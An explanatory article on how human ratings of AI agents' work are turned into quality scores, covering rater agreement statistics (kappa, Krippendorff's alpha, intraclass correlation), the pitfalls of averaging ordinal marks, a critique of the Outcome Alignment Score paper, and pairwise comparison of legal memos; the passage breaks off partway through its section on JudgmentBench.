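# Human ratings of AI agents' work: scoring, averaging, rater agreement and usefulness

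## How ratings become a quality score, and how rater agreement is measured

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a spreadsheet program. A program can check some of what agents produce, for example by comparing a computed total with the correct one or by running tests on a patch (a change to existing software). A legal memo is harder to check because it has no single correct version. Two good lawyers would write it differently, many versions would serve the client, and a bad one can go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand. The same is true of a slide deck, a logo or a job interview that an agent conducts. For work like this, evaluators ask people to judge the output, meaning the finished work the agent hands over, and turn those judgments into numbers.

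Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, counts creative writing, safety and open-ended reasoning among the tasks that need a judge. It treats disagreement between judges as a separate source of variation, which neither task difficulty nor model ability explains. Evaluators often use another language model as an automated grader because it is cheap, but it has its own leniency and quirks, so the same statistics apply to it.

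An output's stakeholders can include an expert in the field, the client who commissioned the work, the maintainer who has to keep the code running, and the user talking to the agent. They look for different things, so one group's scores may not predict another's. A tax lawyer may mark a memo down for missing an exception that the client would never notice. The client may reject an error-free memo because it takes forty pages to answer a yes-or-no question. A maintainer may turn down a patch for duplicating code elsewhere in the project, even if it passes every test.

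### Completion rate and quality score

A completion rate is the share of tasks on which the agent met a stated success criterion, while a quality score is computed from raters' judgments. Raters can give each output an absolute rating, such as 8 out of 10, and the score is the mean of those ratings. They can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels attached, and add up the points. Or they can compare two outputs and pick the better one, which gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the agent's output.

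Two agents can have similar mean ratings but differ widely in how often their work is usable. Suppose each attempts ten tasks, and a client would use any output rated 7 or higher. The first agent gets six 9s and four 2s, and the second gets ten 6s. Their mean ratings are nearly equal, at 6.2 and 6.0, but the first agent produced usable work on 60% of the tasks and the second on none. The quality score also depends on how missing work is counted. If an agent crashes on half its tasks and averages 8 on the rest, its score is 8 when raters score only what they receive and 4 when the evaluator enters a zero for each missing output.

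Acceptance is a rater's yes-or-no verdict on whether an output could serve as the commissioned work. The share of accepted outputs is a completion rate, but it depends on human judgment, so everything below about disagreement between raters also applies to it.

Taking a mean also assumes that the steps between marks are equal. Most rating scales are only ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to treat the steps as equal when the scale has at least five marks and they are roughly evenly spaced. A more careful method is a threshold model, which assumes a continuous hidden quality with cut points where a rater moves from one mark to the next. If a rater almost never gives a 5, the model assigns that rater a high last cut point, so the habit does not distort the estimate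 of the output's quality.

### A rating in four parts

The usual statistical model splits each rating into a sum:

rating = average level + quality of the output + severity of the rater + leftover error

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) uses the same sum for clinical measurements, with a patient in place of the output and a systematic bias in place of severity. The average level is the rating that typical raters give typical outputs, say 6.5 out of 10. Quality is how far an output is above or below that level. Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower or higher than other raters, and it is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. If an output is one point better than average, the rater is half a point strict and the leftover error is +1, the rating is 6.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 8.

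Leftover error includes tiredness, misreading and inconsistency, as well as a rater's particular reaction to one output, such as a designer's dislike of its typeface. In *Intraclass Correlations*, which later work on rater reliability commonly builds on, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) give that reaction its own term in their model. They note that it can't be estimated separately from ordinary error unless each rater scores the same output more than once.

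Averaging reduces leftover error because the errors of different raters partly cancel. If one rater's error has variance E (the average squared distance from the mean), the average of k independent raters has error variance E/k. Differences in severity also partly cancel when a panel includes strict and lenient raters, but any strictness or leniency the whole panel shares stays in the average. If all three reviewers trained at a firm where nobody gives more than a 7, having them score more outputs will not correct for that.

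To put numbers on this, let Q be the variance of quality between outputs and S the variance of severity between raters. When k randomly chosen raters all score the same n outputs, the standard error of the agent's mean rating is

√( Q/n + S/k + E/(nk) )

With Q = 2.25, S = 1 and E = 1, which are invented but plausible values for a ten-point scale, the standard error for 50 outputs and 3 raters is 0.62 points. Increasing the sample to 500 outputs lowers it only to 0.58, because the term S/k does not depend on n. Keeping the 50 outputs but using 12 raters instead of 3 lowers it to 0.36. The formula still understates the error because it treats the panel as a random sample of all the raters who matter, and so leaves out any bias shared by everyone the evaluator could recruit.

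Shared severity matters less when one panel scores two agents, because it shifts both scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If different panels score the agents, or if a deployed agent's reviewers change from one month to the next, a difference in severity can be mistaken for a difference in quality.

What remains in a comparison by a single panel is set out by Stanford AIMS Lab as an error variance with three terms:

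(agent × task)/tasks + (agent × rater)/raters + leftover/(tasks × raters)

The first numerator is the variance caused by some tasks happening to suit one agent, and the second is the variance caused by some raters happening to like one agent's style. When raters' tastes in style differ strongly, adding tasks helps little compared with adding raters.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

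Nobody can observe the four parts of a rating directly, so evaluators have two or more raters score the same outputs and then check how closely the ratings match. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which the raters give the same judgment.

Raw agreement can be high merely because raters use one label much more often than the others. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, imagines two coders who label 10% of patients as depressed and 90% as not depressed, entirely at random. They agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of patients. Artstein, writing on text annotation, gives a more extreme example in which annotators look for passages that rename a gene. About 200 of the more than 19,000 words and symbols in the text qualify. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols, with none in common, they would still agree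 that 98% of the data contain no renaming.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p be the observed share of agreement and c the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each category. Then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The denominator is the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the raters achieved. In Hallgren's worked example, two coders diagnose 100 patients and agree on 79, 42 without depression and 37 with it. One coder found depression in 50 patients and the other in 45, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.45 for "present" plus 0.50 × 0.55 for "absent", or 0.50. Kappa is (0.79 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.58.

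Correcting for chance can make kappa low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare, as acceptance can be for difficult commissions. Say two clients judge 100 outputs and each accepts five, two of them the same. They agree on 94 outputs. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. If each client had accepted half the outputs, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. Hallgren calls this the prevalence problem and thinks the low values don't represent the raters' real reliability. The low value is arguably fair here, though, because the clients mostly accepted different outputs. Readers need the acceptance rates to interpret kappa.

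Plain kappa also treats all disagreements equally, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives a larger penalty when the two ratings are further apart. It still handles only two raters, and both must have rated every output.

Krippendorff's alpha drops those restrictions. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

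α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is calculated from ratings of the same output, and expected disagreement from ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, each rate ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. The twenty ratings include fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely above chance.

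For scales with more than two values, the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between ratings. The nominal version counts any mismatch as 1, the interval version squares the numerical difference, and the ordinal version uses the number of ratings that lie between the two values in rank order. For the same table of four observers and twelve items, with seven of the 48 ratings missing, Krippendorff gets 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal ones and 0.849 with interval ones. The ordinal and interval results are higher because most disagreements in that table are between neighbouring values, which those versions treat as smaller than other disagreements. An item with only one rating contributes nothing because there is no other rating to compare it with.

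Researchers disagree over which coefficient to report and how high it has to be (see "What published agent evaluations report about rater agreement").

### Intraclass correlation: consistency and absolute agreement

For numerical ratings the common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variance in ratings that is due to the outputs. It follows directly from the four-part model, and it comes in two versions that treat severity differently. With Q, S and E as above:

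ICC for consistency = Q / (Q + E)

ICC for absolute agreement = Q / (Q + S + E)

The consistency version is high when raters put the outputs in the same order with the same gaps between them, even if one rater is far stricter. The absolute-agreement version also counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

Suppose rater A gives three memos 9, 7 and 5, and rater B gives them 8, 6 and 4. Exact agreement is 0%, and kappa is also 0 because the raters never use the same mark. Yet the ordinary correlation between the two lists is 1, because B always scores one point lower than A.

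For the ICCs, we estimate the three variances from the data. The memos' average marks are 8.5, 6.5 and 4.5, and the raters' averages are 7 and 6. The raters differ by exactly one point on every memo, so there is no leftover error and E = 0. The variance of the memo averages is 4, which gives Q = 4, and the variance of the two rater averages is 0.5, which gives S = 0.5. (With some leftover error, both estimates would need a small deduction.) The consistency ICC is 4/4 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 4/4.5 = 0.89. Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances is also lowered by the one-point gap, to 0.86.

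If B in the example is three points stricter than A and gives 6, 4 and 2, S rises to 4.5 and the absolute-agreement ICC falls to 0.47, while the consistency ICC is still 1. If instead the gap stays at one point but the memos are more alike, with A giving 8, 7 and 6 and B giving 7, 6 and 5, Q falls to 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC falls to 0.67, even though the raters are no worse than before. Hallgren describes this effect, called restriction of range, using coders who rate therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. In a clinic where nearly every therapist earns a 4 or a 5, reliability drops even if the coders make errors of the same size. Similarly, careful raters can produce a low ICC when agents' outputs are uniformly competent.

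The choice between the consistency and absolute-agreement ICC depends on how the ratings will be used. Consistency is enough if the same panel scores every agent and the ratings are used only to rank them. If each rater handles a separate batch and the evaluator pools the scores, differences in severity add noise to the comparison, and Shrout and Fleiss recommend the absolute-agreement form. A fixed threshold such as "8 or better counts as usable" also calls for absolute agreement, since a strict rater and a lenient one will pass different numbers of outputs. Liljequist and colleagues advise computing both. If the two values are nearly equal, differences in severity are probably small. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC suggests that some raters are systematically stricter.

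### One rater or a panel's average

An ICC can describe the reliability of a single rater's marks or of an average over several raters. The second is always higher as long as the first is above zero. Shrout and Fleiss applied six forms of the ICC to one set of data, four judges' ratings of six targets:

| Form of ICC | One judge | Average of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Form for designs with new judges for each target | 0.17 | 0.44 |
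| Absolute agreement, same judges throughout | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency, same judges throughout | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The same 24 ratings give values from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the form of ICC. The form in the first row isn't well suited to these data because all four judges rated every target, and using it will on average understate reliability. The forms in the other two rows answer legitimate questions, but their values still range from 0.29 to 0.91, so a published "ICC of 0.9" is close to uninformative if the form isn't named.

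The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two columns. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

It follows from the E/k rule above. Averaging leaves the variance of quality unchanged and divides the unwanted variance by k, so the share due to quality rises. With r = 0.4, that share is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, for three raters and 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, for six. Reaching 0.9 takes fourteen raters, so the returns diminish quickly, and adding raters is expensive when they are lawyers or engineers.

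The formula assumes that raters make errors independently and are roughly interchangeable. Raters who discuss an output before scoring it, or who all see the same model answer first, share some of their errors, so a third or sixth opinion adds less than the formula predicts.

A panel's average rating can be much more reliable than a single rater's, so the panel's reliability should not be used to draw conclusions about individuals. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Bayes in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. Bayes correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average over all 30, but then generalised to single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. People evaluating agents can make the same mistake. A panel's average may separate good outputs from bad ones very reliably and still be a poor guide to what the next client will think of a given memo.

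### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether ratings would come out the same with other raters or on another day. Validity is whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. Unreliable ratings are mostly noise, so they cannot be valid in any useful sense, but reliable ratings can still be invalid. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly repeatable but wrong.

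Raters who share a bias will agree because of it. Suppose three reviewers of legal memos all reward length and a confident tone, and none looks up the citations. Their scores may agree almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.9, even though the top-rated memo relies on a case that does not exist. Averaging the scores does not remove the bias, since all three share it, and adding reviewers with the same habits would only make the wrong result look more certain.

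Changing the procedure reveals some shared biases. For instance, automated graders tend to favour whichever of two answers comes first. The evaluator can swap the order and count how often the verdict flips, or randomise the order so that the preference averages out. Swapping the order does not reveal a preference for length or polish. To detect that, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a check that the cited cases exist, or a record of whether the client could use the memo without having a lawyer redo it.

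## The Outcome Alignment Score: averaging experts' marks out of ten

The plainest way to turn marks into a quality score is to average them. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose such an average as one of eleven measures for comparing agents across lines of business. The authors, who work at the software company Writer, call it the Outcome Alignment Score. It is meant to capture how well an agent's output matches the quality or business expectations that stakeholders have set:

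score = sum of evaluators' scores / number of evaluations

In the paper's example, evaluators score five claims 9, 8, 9, 7 and 8 out of ten, for an average of 41/5 = 8.2.

The formula divides the total score by the number of evaluations rather than the number of outputs, so claims scored by more experts count for more. Suppose three experts each give one claim a 9 and a single expert gives another claim a 5. The formula gives 32/4 = 8.0, while averaging the two claims' mean scores gives 7.0. The two methods give the same result when every claim gets the same number of evaluations.

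### What five ratings can support

The squared distances of the five marks from their average of 8.2 add up to 2.8. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.84, so the standard error of the average is 0.84/√5, or about 0.37. With so few marks, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about 7.2 to 9.2.

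AlShikh and colleagues report scores for four agent designs. The ReAct design alternates between reasoning and acting, the chain-of-thought design works through a problem in long written steps, the tool-augmented design relies mostly on external tools, and the hybrid design switches between these approaches. The researchers generated all 3,000 task outcomes by computer, including the experts' marks, so no human rated the agents' work.

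| Agent design | Tasks completed | Outcome Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 79.3% | 7.76 |
| Chain-of-thought | 81.7% | 8.18 |
| Tool-augmented | 85.1% | 8.11 |
| Hybrid | 88.8% | 8.58 |

Five marks averaging 8.2 could have come from the best design or the worst, because all four designs' averages lie in the interval from 7.2 to 9.2. Averaging each design's marks separately in five fields (healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service) gives twenty averages, which also lie in that interval, ranging from 7.50 to 8.68.

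How many ratings would be enough? For a comparison of two agents, the usual approximation is

ratings per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. This 0.84 is unrelated to the standard deviation above. The hybrid design leads the chain-of-thought design by 0.4 points. With a variance of 0.70, detecting that gap takes about 69 ratings per agent. The chain-of-thought design leads the tool-augmented one by only 0.07 points, which would take more than 2,200 ratings per agent to detect.

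Five marks are also too few to estimate the variance reliably. AlShikh and colleagues report that the gap of 0.42 between the ReAct and chain-of-thought designs equals 0.41 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation close to 1.0 in their simulated marks. With that standard deviation, about 100 ratings would be needed instead of 69. Giving both agents the same claims would reduce the number needed, since a hard claim would then lower both scores. If the two agents' marks on the same claim had a correlation of 0.5, half as many ratings would be enough.

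This arithmetic ignores who gave the marks, and with only one mark per claim, the example can't separate differences between claims from differences between raters. If one expert scored all five claims, that expert's severity shifts every mark equally and doesn't change the standard deviation. With a severity variance of 1, the illustrative value from the previous section, the standard error would be √(0.14 + 1), or 1.07, rather than 0.37. If five experts scored one claim each, severity does add to the spread, but nobody can tell whether the 7 went to a weak piece of work or came from a strict expert. Separating the two requires at least two experts to score the same claims.

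### Three experts and four weights

An appendix to the paper gives a fuller version of the score that does use several raters. Three experts in the field mark each output from 1 to 10 on four dimensions. Correctness covers factual accuracy and sound logic, completeness whether all required elements are there, relevance how well the output fits the task, and presentation its clarity, formatting and professionalism. The marks then combine as

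score = 0.4 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × presentation

AlShikh and colleagues also require a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.70 in each field. If 0.70 is roughly the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2.1/2.4, or about 0.88, for the average of three, which is respectable for ranking outputs. They do not specify whether the threshold applies to the weighted score or to each dimension separately, or which distance between marks to use, and both choices can change alpha.

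Restriction of range could also make the threshold hard to meet when agents do uniformly good work. Suppose experts' overall marks vary as little as in the five-claim example, with a variance of 0.70. Two marks drawn at random from the pool then have an average squared difference of about 1.4. An interval alpha of 0.70 requires the average squared difference between two experts' marks for the same claim to be at most 30% of that, or 0.42. Even experts who never differed by more than one mark would have to agree exactly on at least 58% of the claims.

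A weighted average lets good marks on one dimension make up for bad marks on another. A legal memo that gets 4 for correctness and 10 for everything else scores 1.6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7.6, only slightly below the ReAct design's average. A second memo that gets 9 for correctness and 6 for everything else scores 7.2. The first memo ranks higher, even though the client would have to pay a lawyer to redo it and could probably send out the second after some editing. A memo with the lowest possible mark for correctness and full marks for everything else still gets 6.4.

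The printed weights may not reflect how much each dimension affects the ranking, since that also depends on how widely the marks vary. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 among the outputs, it contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 points of spread to the weighted score. If presentation has a standard deviation of 2.5, it contributes 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. Presentation would then affect the ranking more than correctness, despite having a quarter of the weight. This could plausibly happen with language models, because errors in their work may be harder to spot than its formatting.

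One remedy is to give points only when the result is correct. *AcCoRD* (2026) does this in its evaluation of agents that collaborate with users whose preferences change. Its outcome score is the average degree to which an outcome satisfies the user's preferences, multiplied by 1 if the outcome achieves the goal and by 0 if it does not. Under such a rule, the first memo gets nothing for its layout if its answer is wrong. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as success, and a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. Borderline verdicts also matter a lot in small samples. With five tasks, reversing one verdict can move the average by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two marks out of ten.

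### Whether ordinal marks can be averaged

Both versions of the score treat the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the classic objection in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order conveys the same information, so a sound statistic should not depend on the choice of labels. The median meets this requirement because the same case stays in the middle, but the mean does not. Stevens's examples of ordinal scales include the hardness of minerals and grades of leather, and marks for the quality of a memo are much like grades of leather.

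The choice of labels can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical case, a client rates five outputs from each of two agents on a five-step scale. The steps are usually labelled 1 to 5, but the client could instead label each one with the hours that such an output saves on an eight-hour job.

| Verdict | Usual label | Hours saved | First agent's outputs | Second agent's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
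| Unusable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Needs heavy rework | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs some rework | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Needs a light edit | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ready to use | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The second agent scores higher with the usual labels, 3.4 to 3.2, but the first scores higher when the verdicts are counted in hours, 6.2 to 4.8. The verdicts are the same in both cases, and both sets of labels preserve their order.

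The second agent has the better median under every possible relabelling, because its median output is ready to use while the first agent's needs some rework. But two of the second agent's five outputs are worthless, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones may well prefer the first agent. Following Stevens's rule keeps arbitrary labels from affecting a comparison, but it doesn't ensure that the comparison is the one the client needs.

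Stevens accepted computing means on ordinal scales, conceding the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the means are wrong to the extent that the steps between scale points are unequal.

*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) collects several objections to Stevens's rule. In one example, two pet owners and two people without pets rate their satisfaction with life on a four-step scale. If the steps are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t test (the standard test for a difference between two means) finds no significant difference, with p = 0.106. If they are numbered 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, p falls below 0.001. A researcher can reasonably reply that the different result doesn't matter because nobody would use the second set of numbers. Williams also points out that tests such as the t test rest on assumptions about how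 errors are distributed, not about the level of measurement. Defenders of means add that studies going back to the 1930s found these tests robust when the data violate their assumptions.

The reply about absurd labels is weaker for agents' work than for life satisfaction. Hours saved is a sensible scale for a client, arguably more sensible than 1 to 5, and it reversed the ranking above. Williams does not think researchers can ignore the problem. He rejects the argument that adding up several ordinal items produces an interval scale, because addition gives no way to check that the steps are equal. His objection applies to the four-dimension version of the Outcome Alignment Score, which adds up items in this way.

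Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, offer a more useful test than choosing between mean and median, which is whether one distribution of ratings dominates the other. One agent dominates another if, at every step of the scale, at least as large a share of its outputs reaches that step or a higher one. No renumbering of the steps that keeps their order can then put the second agent ahead, so comparing means is safe for ranking them. In the example above, neither agent dominates, because the second has more outputs that are ready to use but fewer that need at most some rework.

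Schnuerch and colleagues illustrate crossing with invented survey data on how often people feel sad. Marines answer "never" more often than students do (40% against 5%), but they also answer "always" more often (30% against 20%). The students have the higher average, which hides the fact that a larger share of Marines are always sad. A test based on ranks would hide it too. The tables in the Outcome Alignment Score paper list only averages for the four agent designs, so they don't show whether the distributions cross.

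### Hidden quality and the ceiling of the scale

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, made a strong case against averaging. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mention Likert scales, which measure agreement, and found that every article analysing ordinal data had treated the labels as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. In one example with star ratings for two films, one film came out ahead in a t test and the other in an ordinal model. Averaging several items did not solve the problem.

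They recommend the ordered-probit model instead, a version of the previous section's threshold model in which hidden quality follows a bell curve. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give an example with four possible answers and a hidden opinion that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first cut point is at −1 and the second at 1, the probability of the second answer is the area under the curve between them, 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. Fitting the model means finding the cut points and the averages that best reproduce how often raters used each mark. The cut points need not be evenly spaced.

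A ceiling on the scale can reverse the order of two agents' average marks even when the cut points are evenly spaced. Suppose experts round hidden quality to the nearest whole mark, and everything above 9.5 gets a 10. The first agent's hidden quality averages 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second's averages 9 with a standard deviation of 3. Their expected marks are 8.48 and 8.25. The second agent's best work gets a 10 however good it is, while its poor work lowers its average by nearly the full amount. An ordered-probit model that allows each agent its own spread could still show that the second agent's average quality is higher.

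In this example, 98% of the first agent's outputs earn a 7 or better, against 80% of the second's. A client who can use anything rated 7 or above would choose the first agent. The simple mean also favours that agent, but only by accident. The ordered-probit model estimates average hidden quality correctly if its assumptions hold, but part of that average comes from quality above the top of the scale, which no rater recorded. For this client, the share of outputs at 7 or above is more informative than either average.

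The ordinal model has a clearer advantage when evaluators want to detect small differences with few ratings. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) simulated human ratings of computer-generated text, using noise levels from existing datasets. They ran 100 simulated experiments for each combination of sample size, number of raters and size of difference. The ordinal model detected real differences more often in every setting, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the usual linear model with 100. But the simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit process, which the ordinal model assumes, so the saving in texts could be smaller with real raters. Howcroft and Rieser also found that clearer definitions and instructions made ratings less noisy, a gain that doesn't depend on the choice of model.

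Evaluators of AI systems have begun to adopt these methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that can analyse ratings from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10 with an ordinal model. Users must specify which tasks have ordinal scores, and the tool does not use that model for already aggregated scores. An evaluator who keeps only the weighted Outcome Alignment Score therefore can't use the ordinal model, so the individual marks are worth keeping.

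Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, note that leaderboards still routinely treat ordinal scores as if their steps were equal. They favour a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and also corrects for severity. For each step it sets

log odds of mark k over mark k − 1 = agent's ability − task's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for mark k

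In their simulations of 30 AI models, simple averaging and win rates levelled off well short of the true ranking when the schedule of comparisons was unbalanced, even in the largest samples. Their model combines ratings with pairwise comparisons and came closer. (The next section, "Lawyers judging legal work: rubric scores against pairwise comparisons", compares the two kinds of judgment.)

High agreement between raters doesn't prove that a scale works as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten items concerning hate speech, most of them with five possible answers. On the item about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, enough to meet the 0.70 requirement for the Outcome Alignment Score, but the thresholds between answers were out of order. Each threshold is the point on the hidden scale where a rater is equally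 likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, so the thresholds should rise from one answer to the next. If they don't, at least one answer is not the most likely choice at any level of severity, and the scale has fewer working steps than it appears to have. Human raters had also failed to use the five answers to the item about genocide as intended, so the questionnaire's creators had already cut them to two.

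A ten-point scale gives raters even more steps to misuse. Experts whose marks for agents' work are almost all 7s, 8s and 9s are in effect using a three-point scale.

### The correlation with completed tasks

AlShikh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the Outcome Alignment Score and the completion rate. They regard this and other high correlations as support for the framework's internal consistency. If the marks had come from real experts, the correlation would suggest that a quality score is a good substitute for a completion rate.

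AlShikh and colleagues simulated the experts' scores. They gave each agent design an average and a standard deviation for every measure, based on the literature and consultation with experts. They then adjusted for the difficulty of each field, added random noise and drew the outcomes. In their results they describe the score as quality judged by human evaluators, but in their limitations they acknowledge that they simulated this judgment and that real evaluators might behave differently. The correlation therefore reflects the simulation's settings and is not evidence about real raters.

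The reported correlation of 0.82 is also hard to reproduce. The paper gives both measures for each of the four designs in each of the five fields, and the correlation across those twenty pairs is about 0.52. Across the four designs' overall averages it is 0.91, though with only four points a conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to almost 1. AlShikh and colleagues do not state whether they calculated 0.82 from individual tasks, the twenty combinations or something else.

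The choice matters because nearly all of the relationship between completion and quality scores comes from differences between designs. Subtracting each design's average from its five results leaves a correlation of 0.04. For example, the chain-of-thought design completes only 70% of finance tasks, its worst result by far, but gets its highest quality score there, 8.23. The tool-augmented design completes 89% of marketing tasks but gets its lowest score there, 7.86. This pattern would arise if the settings gave the hybrid design a high baseline on both measures, and if the difficulty of a field affected completion but had little effect on the marks. In these data, the score is almost no help in finding out which kinds of work an agent fails at.

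Real marks following the paper's protocol would probably show a stronger link, but partly because experts in the field would both decide whether each task succeeded and mark its correctness, which makes up 40% of the score. If the same expert did both, overlooking an error would tend to raise both measures. A fair test needs a verdict on completion from a source other than the markers, such as the automated tests and maintainers' decisions discussed in "Software work: passing tests, maintainers' verdicts and developers' own estimates".

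## Lawyers judging legal work: rubric scores against pairwise comparisons

A lawyer may struggle to decide whether a memo deserves a 7 or an 8 but still know which of two memos is better. In a pairwise comparison, evaluators only pick the better one, so they don't have to assume that the steps between marks are equal. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both pairwise comparison and rubric scoring on a shared set of 30 legal tasks. The lawyers came much closer to the intended ranking when they compared outputs in pairs, although a preference for longer documents may explain much of the advantage.

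### From comparisons to a scale

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An object does not make exactly the same impression every time someone judges it. Its impressions scatter around a typical value, which is the object's place on the scale. If two objects are far apart, the better one nearly always makes the better impression. If they are close together, their impressions overlap and the weaker one often wins. The share of comparisons each object wins therefore shows how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the law, impressions of both objects vary independently along bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and

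distance = x × σ × √2

Here x is the share of wins converted into standard deviations on a bell curve, so x is 0 when an output wins 50% of comparisons and about 1 when it wins 84%. An output that wins 66.9% has an x of 0.44, which puts it 0.62σ above its rival. A small difference produces only a slight majority of wins, as Thurstone noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), so detecting the difference takes many comparisons.

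Comparison also removes the effect of a rater's severity, because it applies equally to both outputs. Whitehouse and Pollitt make this argument about students' work in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. As long as a judge can see which piece is better, it doesn't matter where the judge would place each one on an absolute scale.

Most researchers now turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces Thurstone's bell curve with a similar curve that is easier to work with. Each output has a strength θ, and

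P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Suppose lawyers compare three memos and make 15 judgments on each pair. Memo A beats B 10 times and C 12 times, and B beats C 10 times. Strengths of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C reproduce these results. The exponentials of these strengths are about 2, 1 and 0.5, and a memo's chance of winning is its exponential divided by the sum of the pair's exponentials. A's chance is therefore 2/3, or 67%, against B and 2/2.5, or 80%, against C. B's chance against C is 1/1.5, or 67%.

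Real results rarely fit this neatly. If A had beaten C only 8 times, the best-fitting strengths would be 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The model would predict that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time, whereas the lawyers would have preferred A 67% and 53% of the time. With 15 judgments per pair, a gap this size could easily be chance. But it could also mean that C has some merit that lawyers notice only when comparing it with A, which a single scale can't represent.

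Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so adding 1 to all three changes nothing. Analysts usually fix the sum of the strengths at zero. Three useless memos can therefore have the same strengths as three excellent ones.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education, and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They randomly split the judges in each set into two groups, fitted the model to each group and correlated the two sets of strengths. The median correlation was 0.79, or about 0.88 for a full panel by the Spearman–Brown formula. Taste tests of coffee, ice cream and pizza were less reliable than other studies of their size, even with more than 100 comparisons per item, possibly because people like different things. Comparisons of legal memos could also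 be less reliable if lawyers value different things in them.

### Thirty tasks at three levels of quality

The 30 tasks in JudgmentBench come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 tasks owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen of the 30 concern transactions and fourteen concern litigation. One task is to chart the harms a witness described in a deposition, and another is to write an indemnification clause that favours the client more. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. Each rubric has between 2 and 26 criteria. Responses gain points for structure, style and substance and lose points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

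To test which method ranks outputs better, the researchers needed outputs whose order they already knew, so they had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write some at three levels of quality. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. The researchers did not rank outputs by court results because a weak brief can win when the law clearly favours its side.

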